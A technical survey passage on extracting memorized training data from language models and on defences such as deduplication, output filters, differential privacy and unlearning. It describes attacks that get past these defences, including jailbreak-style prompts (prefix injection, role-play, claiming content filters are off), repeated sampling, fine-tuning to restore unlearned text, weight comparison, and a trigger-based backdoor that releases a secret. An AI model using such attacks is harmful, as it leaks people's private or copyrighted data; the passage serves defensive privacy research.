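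Other results suggest that duplicates survive deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that deduplication reduced memorization of text that had occurred up to about 100 times, but not of text that had occurred 408 times or more. In the attacks with Wikipedia snippets, Pythia models trained on deduplicated data leaked about as many distinct strings as the ordinary versions. Pythia's developers removed near-duplicate documents, but this leaves passages that recur in otherwise different documents.

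### Blocking copies in the output

The simplest output filter compares a reply with an index of the training data and blocks the reply if it contains a long enough match. A stricter filter checks each token before it is added to the reply. If the token would complete a string of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the filter rejects it and the model must generate a different one.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that stopped every exact match, but the model still leaked training text (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). If a prompt was restyled slightly, such as by typing it in capitals, the model continued in that style and the filter found no exact match. Sometimes the original prompt was enough, because the model could change a detail and then return to the memorized passage.

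Any filter that blocks only runs of n matching tokens will miss a text with one change in every n tokens. If n is 10, 90 percent of the tokens can still match, and if n is 50, 98 percent can. In Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), continuations that nearly matched the training data were on average about 24 times as common as exact matches. A looser filter would catch more of these near matches but also block more legitimate quotations and standard code.

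An output filter can reveal the training data it is meant to protect. If an attacker can get the model to repeat text they supply, they could take a sentence they know from the training data and try one phone number after another in it. The number that the filter blocks is probably the real one.

Commercial providers now filter outputs, block suspicious prompts and limit what the interface reveals. These measures make attacks slower and more expensive, but the output filters did little to stop the book extraction of 2025.

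Output filters don't help once the weights are public, because the filter is a separate program on the provider's computers, and someone who runs the model on their own machine doesn't have to run the filter. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, put the protection inside the model instead. They inserted a layer just before the step that predicts the next token and trained it to pass on less detail, which made passages from four books harder to extract. But they left the original weights unchanged, so anyone who downloaded such a model could remove the layer.

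### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

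and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that the record hardly changes which models are likely to result. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Developers meet the condition by capping each record's influence and adding noise.

The definition leads directly to a limit on extraction. Let S be the set of models from which a certain attacker would recover a secret. If the attacker would guess the secret with probability κ from a model trained without it, then

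chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that this holds for an attacker who knows the text before the secret, sends any number of prompts and sees every token probability. It also holds for an attacker who has the weights, because the definition covers the model itself and not just its replies.

An attacker would guess a random ten-digit number with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the number occurs in one record, differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 0 limits the attacker's probability of guessing it to e² × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it occurs in k records, removing them one at a time contributes a factor of e² at each step, so the limit is e^(2k) × 10⁻¹⁰.

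| Records that contain the number | Upper limit on the chance of extraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 12 | no useful limit |

With ten records, the guarantee limits the chance of extraction to at most one in twenty. This is little protection, though the actual risk may be much lower.

The limit also depends on how many guesses the attacker can check. Someone who can test a million numbers, for example by trying them as account numbers, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one without the model. If the number appears in one record, the guarantee caps that chance at about 7 in 10,000 with the model.

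The definition of a record, or unit of protection, therefore matters as much as ε. If a record is a page and someone's phone number is on ten pages, that person gets the weak guarantee in the table. If a record is everything one person has written, all of that person's own text counts as one record, but what other people have written about them is in those people's records.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that was then the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens.

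Google trained VaultGemma on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, which includes some documents up to seven times. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. For the ten-digit number in a document that occurs seven times, the limit is therefore at least the 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ in the table, and other copies on the web would raise it. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

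Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples. The model never reproduced the next 50, even when Google allowed differences of up to 10 percent. The same test detected memorization in every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison. If the samples were representative, the test would probably have detected a memorization rate above about three in a million. This is strong evidence that simple known-prefix attacks fail against VaultGemma, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who samples each passage thousands of times.

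The protection came with a large loss of ability.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods rather than from privacy. But a model that can't learn much from any single sequence is bound to miss rare facts.

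A model trained with differential privacy also tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with false facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Articles by the differentially private VaultGemma were less accurate than those by the ordinary Gemma models.

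Many developers add differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. This protects the fine-tuning data, but the model can still leak anything it memorized earlier. Even for the fine-tuning data, the benefit measured can be modest. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that differential privacy reduced leaks of personal names more consistently than other methods, but even the best methods reduced direct memorization by only about 40 percent.

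### From a privacy guarantee to extraction risk

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that a guarantee against telling two training sets apart doesn't measure extraction risk. Differential privacy, like membership inference, concerns how much a record changes a text's probability, whereas extraction depends on how high that probability is. If a model trained without one particular copy of a famous line still has a 20 percent chance of completing it, then at ε = 2 the simple limit on that chance with the copy included is e² × 0.2, which is more than 1 and so rules out nothing.

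Che and colleagues replied in August that the two results are compatible. They proved that any secret an attacker extracts despite the guarantee must already have been fairly easy to guess. How easy depends on ε. Differential privacy therefore works well for random numbers that occur once, and poorly for text that a model would produce anyway.

For copyrighted books, repetition is the bigger problem. A model that has never seen a particular 50-token passage from a novel is extremely unlikely to produce it. Suppose the probability is 10⁻²¹. With ε at 2, one copy in the training data raises the limit on that probability only to about 7 × 10⁻²¹, but 25 copies raise it above 1, where it gives no protection. A popular passage could easily occur in 25 places on the web.

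Liu and colleagues propose measuring the cost of extraction directly, as the level b at which an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average. The protected string that is easiest to extract determines the level:

b = −log₂(highest probability of extracting any protected string in one query)

To estimate that probability, they assume that the attacker can adjust the decoding as well as possible for each token. A token that the model ranks third can never have a probability above one third, because at least two others are as likely or likelier. In general, the limit for a token of rank r is 1/r. Suppose the true token ranks first at 47 of a passage's 50 positions, second at two and third at one. The limit for the whole passage is

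1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12

so an attacker would need at least 12 queries on average, and b is about 3.6. One pass through the model gives all the ranks. When a token ranks below those whose probabilities the interface reveals, the method uses the model's ordinary probability instead.

The measure can also be used to compare defences. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on passages from a collection of books. Without any defence, an attacker with 2³² queries (about 4.3 billion) could extract 20 percent of the strings. Chat training plus further training to discourage verbatim copying reduced this to 0.4 percent, and limiting the interface as well reduced it to 0.03 percent. In separate tests on a fine-tuned GPT-2, differential privacy also reduced extraction, but making ε smaller helped much less than one might expect, especially for strings of ten tokens.

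The estimate is cautious in some ways, since no real attacker knows the rank of every correct token. But it assumes that the best prompt is the text that comes before the passage. Che and colleagues built models that released a secret only after a special trigger and otherwise behaved as though they had never seen it. A test that uses only the passage and its true opening would miss this. Only someone who controls the training can plant such a trigger, so this matters more if the developer is dishonest. The overall level can also hide how much an attacker can extract, because b falls to zero if greedy decoding reproduces even one string. For most large models, the share of strings that an attacker can extract within a given budget is more informative.

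### The weakest attacker who defeats each defence

| Defence | Whom it stops | Weakest attacker who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Most people who sample at random and take whatever training text appears | Someone who samples at random, if many near-copies remain; someone who knows the opening, if the passage occurs once |
| Exact-match filter | A user who asks for a passage word for word | A user who asks for it with small changes |
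| Differential privacy with ε = 2 for each sequence | Anyone, even with the weights, who wants a hard-to-guess secret from one sequence | Possibly an ordinary user, if the secret is easy to guess or occurs in about ten sequences |

The exact-match filter is the weakest of the three because an attacker can get past it without special knowledge or access. Deduplication makes extraction by random sampling harder, and it keeps working after a developer releases the weights. Only differential privacy comes with a proof. The last entry in its row shows where that proof stops being useful, not an attack that anyone has carried out on VaultGemma.

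Deduplication and differential privacy also work better together. Reducing ten copies of a record to one lowers the limit for the ten-digit number from 0.05 to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. But deduplication does not help someone whose number appears on ten otherwise different pages. To protect that person, a developer would have to find all ten pages and treat them as one record, which is rarely possible with text scraped from the web.

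## Unlearning against attackers who query or retrain the model

Deduplication and differential privacy only help if a developer applies them before or during training. A developer who later finds that a model has memorized something it shouldn't have can try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted data, called the forget set.

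*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) lists the main reasons for unlearning. People can demand that their personal data be deleted under the GDPR, and rights holders can ask for copyrighted text to be removed. Developers may also want to remove dangerous knowledge, or false information that a model learned from the web. Such requests keep arriving for as long as a model is in use.

The reliable method is exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so most research is on approximate unlearning, which edits the existing model. Researchers still retrain models on small test problems as a baseline. A retrained model can produce some of the forgotten text by correctly predicting it, even though that text wasn't in its training data. An attack on an unlearned model has therefore recovered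 something only if it does better than the same attack on a retrained one.

### How approximate methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. It raises the loss on the forget set, which makes that text less likely:

new weights = old weights + η × (gradient of the loss on the forget set)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The loss is −log p, which has no upper limit as the probability p falls towards zero, so the method has no natural stopping point. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of zero for a model's remaining abilities after gradient ascent. The method can do such damage and still leave some memorized text behind, as Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou point out in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026). Later methods add a second term that keeps the loss low on a retain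 set, a sample of what the model should still know.

Other methods train the model to reply differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies and rewards the model for preferring a reply such as "I don't know" to the memorized answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the unwanted reply. It makes the memorized answer less likely than it was in a frozen copy of the original model. The training updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely, so NPO damages the model less than gradient ascent does.

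A third group of methods works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. RMU trains the model to push its activations for forget-set text in a random direction. LUNAR steers them towards the activations of a model that can't answer the question. Nullify adds a correction to the activations while the model runs, without changing any weights. Zhai and colleagues construct this correction to be nearly zero for questions the model should still answer.

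All of these can stop a model from giving an answer without removing the answer from the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen in the last layer, which turns activations into token probabilities. Suppose the activations were two numbers, a and b, and b encoded a secret date. If unlearning sets the last layer's weight on b to zero, the date can no longer affect the output, but b still contains it. The paper proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that the output can leak nothing while the activations keep as much of the information as before.

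The proof shows only that this can happen, but they also found examples. In one, they asked an NPO-treated model in what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady had hosted Elton John's stag party, and the model answered 2004. When they trained a new output layer on the activations three layers before the end, that layer gave the correct year, 2005.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Most studies of unlearning use one of two benchmarks. TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*). Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

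TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each question, researchers divide the probability each model assigns to some wrong answers by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. They then test statistically whether the two models' ratios differ. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. With only two forgotten authors, there are 40 questions, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference.

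TOFU measures whether a model can still recall facts, and MUSE also measures whether it can reproduce wording. MUSE's forget sets come from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its fact test has the model answer questions about the text, while its verbatim test gives the model the opening of a passage to continue, as in a known-prefix attack.

MUSE scores its verbatim test more loosely than the usual rule of 50 identical tokens. It uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. If the true continuation is "the minister resigned on Monday" and the model outputs "the minister said on Monday", four of the five words match in order and the score is 80 out of 100. Any two news stories share some words in the same order, so even a model that was never trained on the articles won't score zero.

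The next table shows some of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' results, on a scale from 0 to 100. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. BLADE, their method, makes the model uncertain about each token of the forget set, stops once the uncertainty is high enough, and repairs the model's other knowledge between steps.

| Model | Books, wording | Books, facts | News, wording | News, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
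| Retrained | 14.5 | 30.3 | 20.4 | 32.4 |
| NPO | 34.2 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 51.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.2 | 23.8 | 54.2 | 62.8 |
| BLADE | 0.0 | 8.9 | 21.1 | 54.5 |

On the news articles, BLADE reduced recall of wording almost exactly to the retrained model's level, but the model still retained far more of the facts than it should have. That might satisfy a developer with a copyright problem, but it would not satisfy someone who had asked for a medical history to be deleted. On the books, the score of zero for wording is lower than that of a model never trained on them, so the forgotten text stands out, even though the score looks like thorough forgetting.

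### Rephrasing the question

The weakest attacker asks the benchmark's own questions. Zhai and colleagues did this on TOFU and found the correct answer in 97.5 percent of replies before unlearning, 25.3 percent with Nullify switched on, and 8.5 percent from a model retrained without the forgotten data. With Nullify on, this attacker therefore gets about three times as many right answers as guessing would give. Nullify still scored 0.96 on forget quality in the test with ten forgotten authors.

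They also tried about 11,200 prompts from six families of attack. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer.

| Attack | Before unlearning | Nullify | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 63.3 | 22.2 | 8.7 |
| Role-play | 43.4 | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Examples of answered questions first | 38.8 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Part of the answer supplied | 20.2 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
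| Several turns of conversation | 40.5 | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Gap-filling and multiple choice | 28.5 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| Average | 39.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Nullify and the retrained model have the same average across the six attacks, but that is little reassurance because an attacker doesn't have to use them equally. Prefix injection, which usually means telling the model how to begin its reply, got the answer 22.2 percent of the time with Nullify, compared with 8.7 percent with the retrained model. Supplying part of the answer, which is closer to a known-prefix attack, helped much less.

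Nullify's average matches the retrained model's only because it scores far below that model on two families of questions, gap-filling and multiple-choice. A model with no knowledge of the material still gets 21 percent of these right by guessing, while Nullify's model got 3 percent right. In principle, an attacker could exploit that too, by ruling out the options the model picks and looking at the ones it avoids.

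Gupta and colleagues report much higher rates of recovery. They applied four unlearning methods, including NPO, SimNPO and RMU, to a 3-billion-parameter model and asked 40 questions about two forgotten TOFU authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight ways, for example by claiming an academic purpose or announcing that the content filters were off, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a success.

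The attacks succeeded 72.8 to 84.3 percent of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 percent before unlearning. SimNPO leaked in 74.7 percent of cases despite a forget quality of 0.999. Even the "direct" version, which asked only for the full factual answer, worked at least 77.5 percent of the time.

These rates are hard to interpret because the study doesn't include the same test on a retrained model. In one of its main examples, a prompt got SimNPO's model to name Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the name. The judge also made mistakes. It gave a score of 0.739 to a reply that said the same author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven.

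Some of the leaks are clearly real, though. The NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word answer about the influence of another author's parents, which nobody could have guessed. The unlearning methods had left some of the text in the model, but the headline rates probably overstate how much an attacker would learn. Zhai and colleagues' figures are easier to trust because their test required the correct answer itself and they ran the same prompts on a retrained model.

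When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies counted as leaks. For this test, however, they measured word overlap instead of using the judge. They found the most leaks in German and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. One would expect that pattern if they compared the replies with English answers, so the low figure may partly reflect the measure.

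Both studies measured facts. Neither tested whether rephrasing brings back long passages of forgotten text.

### Asking the same question many times

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding. *Leak@k* (2025) argues that these tests miss leaks an attacker would find by sampling repeatedly, and that averaging over sampled replies also misses them, because the average stays low however many times someone asks. The next table applies the earlier formula for repeated queries to three small leak probabilities.

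| Chance that one reply leaks | 10 replies | 64 replies | 200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |

Unlearned models are particularly exposed to this because a method may suppress the start of an answer more than the rest. In an example from the paper, the unlearned answer begins with "13 years". Once sampling produces the token "1", the model assigns much higher probabilities to "3" and then "years". An attacker therefore needs to sample only one unlikely token. Similarly, a chatbot that almost always refuses may recite a passage once it has started.

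Leak@k scores a model by the most revealing reply an attacker should expect among k replies, rather than by the average reply. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 replies to each question to estimate the score for k = 64. On TOFU, the share of questions answered correctly at least once was 84.3 percent before unlearning and 75.9 percent after NPO. After RMU it was 96.7 percent, higher than before unlearning. With a single reply per question, the shares were 26.7, 18.6 and 17.4 percent, respectively. On MUSE's news questions, NPO reduced the 64-reply score only from 96.4 to 90.9.

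These are again tests of facts, and the lack of a retrained model matters even more here because a model with a 2.2 percent chance of guessing each answer would also be right at least once in 64 tries for about 76 percent of the questions. Some of TOFU's questions, such as an author's gender, are far easier to guess than that. The attacker also has to work out which of the 64 replies is correct. Guessing could not plausibly reproduce a long passage, but none of these figures measures how often repeated sampling recovers a forgotten passage word for word.

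A developer can make repeated sampling less useful by training the model to give nearly the same reply every time. *Leak@k* argues that this also removes variety from the model's ordinary replies, and that developers should instead aim for a model that never samples the sensitive tokens.

### Finding out what the owner deleted

All the attackers so far have a list of the forgotten questions and want the answers. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no list and tries to discover which questions the owner made the model forget.

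A model's refusal can reveal enough to do harm. Suppose a hospital makes its assistant forget that a patient received HIV treatment. If the assistant answers ordinary questions about the patient but refuses when someone mentions HIV, the refusal links the patient to HIV.

The attacker sees only the text of the model's replies, but also has the retained prompts, which are questions the model should still answer. From these prompts, the attacker collects names and question patterns, such as "Where was ___ born?", then searches for combinations of the two that make the model refuse. TOFU has 223 names and 3,606 patterns, which make 804,138 combinations, too many to try in practice. Many of the patterns ask the same thing in different words, so Au and colleagues used a language model to merge them into 74 and kept the 30 with short factual answers.

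The program chooses names much as a gambler might look for the best of many slot machines. It keeps an estimate of how often each name leads to a refusal and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each query, it draws a random value for every name from that name's range of uncertainty and picks the name with the highest value. Names it has rarely tried have wide ranges, so it sometimes picks them, but it spends most of its queries on names that keep producing refusals. It rates the patterns in the same way and marks down those that trigger refusals whatever the name. At the end, it retests the leading names with an equal number of queries each, puts the winner into every pattern, and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

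Au and colleagues tested models that had unlearned one randomly chosen subject through DPO, NPO or LUNAR. PISTOL and DUSK are other unlearning benchmarks, and PISTOL concerns relations between pairs of names.

| Benchmark | Queries | Forgotten prompts reconstructed | Reconstructed prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| DUSK | 500 | 86.1% | 68.0% |

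The attack identified the forgotten subject in every run. The prompts it reconstructed were less reliable, since at least three in ten were questions that the model hadn't been asked to forget. A prompt counted as correct if a language model judged it to be on the same topic as a forgotten one, so the attack reveals the topic the owner wanted to hide but not the original wording or the answer.

Suppressing the forgotten answers more thoroughly doesn't prevent the attack from reconstructing the prompts. On PISTOL, the models treated with NPO no longer produced any words of the forgotten answers, but the attack still reconstructed 96.1 percent of the forgotten prompts.

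An outsider would often lack what this attacker has. The retained prompts have to mention the forgotten subject and contain questions of the right kind. If a company removes every trace of a person, the name won't be on the attacker's list. When the models had forgotten two subjects instead of one, the attack still ranked both at the top but sometimes gave the wrong number of forgotten subjects.

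Au and colleagues think a good defence would make questions about forgotten data indistinguishable from ordinary ones. A model trained on no information about a person often invents a plausible answer when asked about them, and an unlearned model could do the same. If the person is real, the model would then make a false statement about them instead of refusing to answer, which creates a different problem for the owner.

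### Attackers who have the weights

Someone who has downloaded an unlearned model can sometimes bring back forgotten text by compressing the model, without any training data. People often compress models by rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of some step size, so that it takes up 4 or 8 bits. Ranjan and colleagues explain that this rounding can erase the small changes made by unlearning. If the step size is 0.1 and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. When this happens to enough weights, some of the forgotten text returns. Users who only want a smaller model could bring it back by accident.

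A more determined attacker retrains the model, much as fine-tuning undid the refusals of ordinary chatbots. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this on MUSE's news articles. After unlearning, they trained each model on a small part of the forget set for 75 steps of four examples each. SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand retraining, and PARS is their own method.

| Method | Wording, before retraining | Wording, after | Facts, before retraining | Facts, after |
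|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | not tested | 63.7 | not tested |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

NPO had almost eliminated recall of wording, but the short retraining brought most of it back. Recall of facts rose much less, partly because the model had never lost it. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests, a retrained model scored 32.4 for facts, well below any of the unlearned models here.

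It isn't clear how much of the returning text had remained in the models after unlearning. After retraining, two of the models scored higher for wording than the original had before any unlearning, so the retraining must have added something new. The paper doesn't say whether the articles used for retraining were also in the test. If they were, the attacker partly got back text they had just supplied. To separate recovery from new learning, one would have to run the same 75 training steps on a model never trained on the articles and compare the scores.

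Studies of factual knowledge support the idea that fine-tuning recovers some of what a model had unlearned, rather than teaching it all again. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Fine-tuning on a few forgotten or closely related examples fully restored their scores on multiple-choice questions, and training on forgotten examples from one field also brought back knowledge in the other. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. The attacker therefore needs text on the right subject, but not necessarily the forgotten text.

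*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also used multiple-choice questions, and found that models treated with the methods that looked best before retraining tended to regain the most accuracy on the forgotten material after it. However, regained accuracy can also reflect general repair of the model. One model treated with gradient ascent regained 16.5 percentage points on the forgotten subject, but its accuracy on general questions rose from 26 to 55 percent at the same time, because gradient ascent had badly damaged the model and retraining had mostly repaired it.

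Relearning results for exact strings can overstate the risk of extraction. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret string out of a model and then trained the model on that same string. It came back within three training steps, with a probability above 90 percent. This is evidence that the edits had not made the secret hard to relearn, but an attacker would have to know the secret already to run this attack, and so would have no need to extract it.

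### Defences against retraining

PARS is designed to remove the forget set from the model's activations as well as its output. During unlearning, it trains extra output layers to recover the forget set from several places inside the model, while changing the model to make those layers fail. This added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one to two hours.

On the news articles, attackers recovered less wording after PARS than after any other method in the comparison. Reisizadeh and colleagues report improvements over SAM of 61 percent for wording and 19 percent for facts, but the scores in their table work out to about 35 and 10 percent. On TOFU, PARS leaked less than NPO before retraining, but afterwards both models answered 20.4 percent of the forgotten questions.

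BLADE resisted attackers who can only send queries well, including those who rephrase questions or search for strings of characters that make a model comply. It did worse when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set. They suspect that BLADE changes the model just enough to make it forget, with no safety margin. BLADE also stores its changes in a small set of added weights, and removing these restores the original model. An owner can therefore undo a deletion easily, but has to merge the added weights into the model before releasing it.

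Nullify doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can run the original model without the correction. Ranjan and colleagues concentrate the changes in a few layers, where they are large enough to survive rounding. Their method kept more of the text suppressed in 8-bit and 4-bit models than competing methods did, but they don't claim it guarantees erasure.

For now, approximate unlearning works best for an owner who keeps the weights private, limits repeated queries and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. Even that owner has to protect old copies of the model, since *TRACE* (2026) rebuilt most forgotten texts almost word for word by comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning.

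## Exact unlearning against an attacker who kept the old model

Exact unlearning produces a new model trained without the forget set. An attacker therefore can't recover the forgotten text from it by rephrasing questions, sampling repeatedly or compressing the weights, as they can with approximate methods.

*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) formally defines unlearning as exact when the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained without the forget set. This guarantee covers only the new model, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn by comparing the new model with the old one.

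An attacker who kept a copy of a model from before unlearning can compare it with the new one to learn about the deleted data. Similarly, a company's total payroll before and after one employee leaves reveals that person's salary, although neither total does so alone. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, attacked models that sort data into classes this way. They could recover what a deleted image looked like by comparing the two models' weights, and could infer its class from the two models' outputs alone. The attacks worked on exact as well as approximate unlearning.

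### What the attacker has

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, attacked large language models after exact unlearning. Their attacker wants to recover particular deleted texts, knows how each one begins, and can compare the token probabilities of the old and new models.

For an open-weight model, the attacker only needs a copy of each version. Many users keep old copies anyway, for instance because they have fine-tuned them. For a model behind an interface, the attacker must have tried to extract the same texts before the deletion and saved the probabilities the interface returned.

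The attacker already knows a large part of each example. For news articles and biology papers, this is the first half of each sentence, and for TOFU's question-answer pairs, it is the whole question.

### Combining the two models' predictions

If someone trained the new model further on the deleted text, it would come to resemble the old one. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the old model's probability for each possible next token as a blend:

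p_old ∝ p_new^(1−λ) × q^λ

Here p_new is the new model's probability for the token, and q is how likely the token is in the deleted text itself. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger if the old model trained longer on the deleted text. The symbol ∝ means that the two sides are equal apart from a factor that is the same for every token. Taking logarithms and dropping that factor gives

log p_old = (1 − λ) × log p_new + λ × log q

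The attacker can see p_old and p_new and wants q. Solving for log q, and writing w for 1/λ, gives

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

The part in brackets is how much the deleted text raised the token's log probability, and w scales it. When w is 1, the formula returns the old model's prediction, and higher values favour tokens to which the old model assigns a higher probability than the new one does.

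With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.20 in the old model and 0.05 in the new one, while token B has 0.30 in both. The scores are

A: 0.20² / 0.05 = 0.8
B: 0.30² / 0.30 = 0.3

An attacker using greedy decoding on the old model alone would choose B. With both models, the attacker chooses A, because A's probability fell to a quarter when the developer removed the text. B is probably just a common word in that position.

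The formula can also reward nonsense. A token with a probability of one in a million in the old model and one in a trillion in the new one would score 1, beating A. To prevent this, the attack considers a token only if

p_old(token) ≥ γ × (highest p_old of any token)

The researchers set γ to 0.00001. In the example, the highest probability in the old model is 0.30, so the cutoff is three in a million, which excludes the nonsense token.

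### What the comparison recovered

Wu and colleagues tested Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and Llama 2 7B. They made each old model by fine-tuning the original weights on a whole dataset, with three passes for Phi and two for Llama. They made each new model by fine-tuning the original weights on the same dataset minus a random 10 percent. They set w to 2 for Phi and 1.4 for Llama, and generated one greedy continuation for each deleted text.

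The table shows the percentage of deleted texts whose continuation was an exact match. WMDP is a benchmark on hazardous knowledge, but the experiment used harmless biology papers from it.

| Data | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
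| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP biology | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP biology | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Half a news sentence is usually much shorter than the 50 tokens that extraction studies normally require, so some matches could be lucky guesses. But the new model, which never saw the deleted text, was right at most about 1 percent of the time, so most of the other matches must come from memorization.

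The researchers also made up 1,000 medical records, trained on them for 11 passes, and then deleted 100 of them. Training for that many passes made memorization much more likely. The attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attacker recovered 14 percent of the deleted records exactly using the old model alone, and 21 percent using both models.

The attack also worked on a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, raising exact matches on TOFU from 1.8 to 5.5 percent. The gain was smaller when the old model had trained on the data for more passes, because it could already reproduce more of the text by itself.

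An attacker would still have to work out which continuations were right, since more than three quarters of them were not exact matches even in the best result for Phi-1.5. The experiments don't measure how well an attacker could do this.

### How much harm the deletion does

Wu and colleagues conclude that unlearning can increase the leakage of the data it is meant to protect. This is true only for an attacker who kept the old model. That attacker could already extract text from it, so the harm caused by unlearning is the increase over what the attacker could extract from the old model alone. For Llama 2 on the news articles, the increase is 5.4 percentage points out of 43.8. For Phi-1.5, it is 12.3 out of 22.4, or more than half.

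Attackers who have only the new model can extract far less than before. On the same news articles, the extraction rate for Llama 2 falls from 38.4 to 1.3 percent. Whether a deletion does more good than harm therefore depends on how many potential attackers kept the old model. Deletion will nearly always be worthwhile for a commercial model whose weights never left the company.

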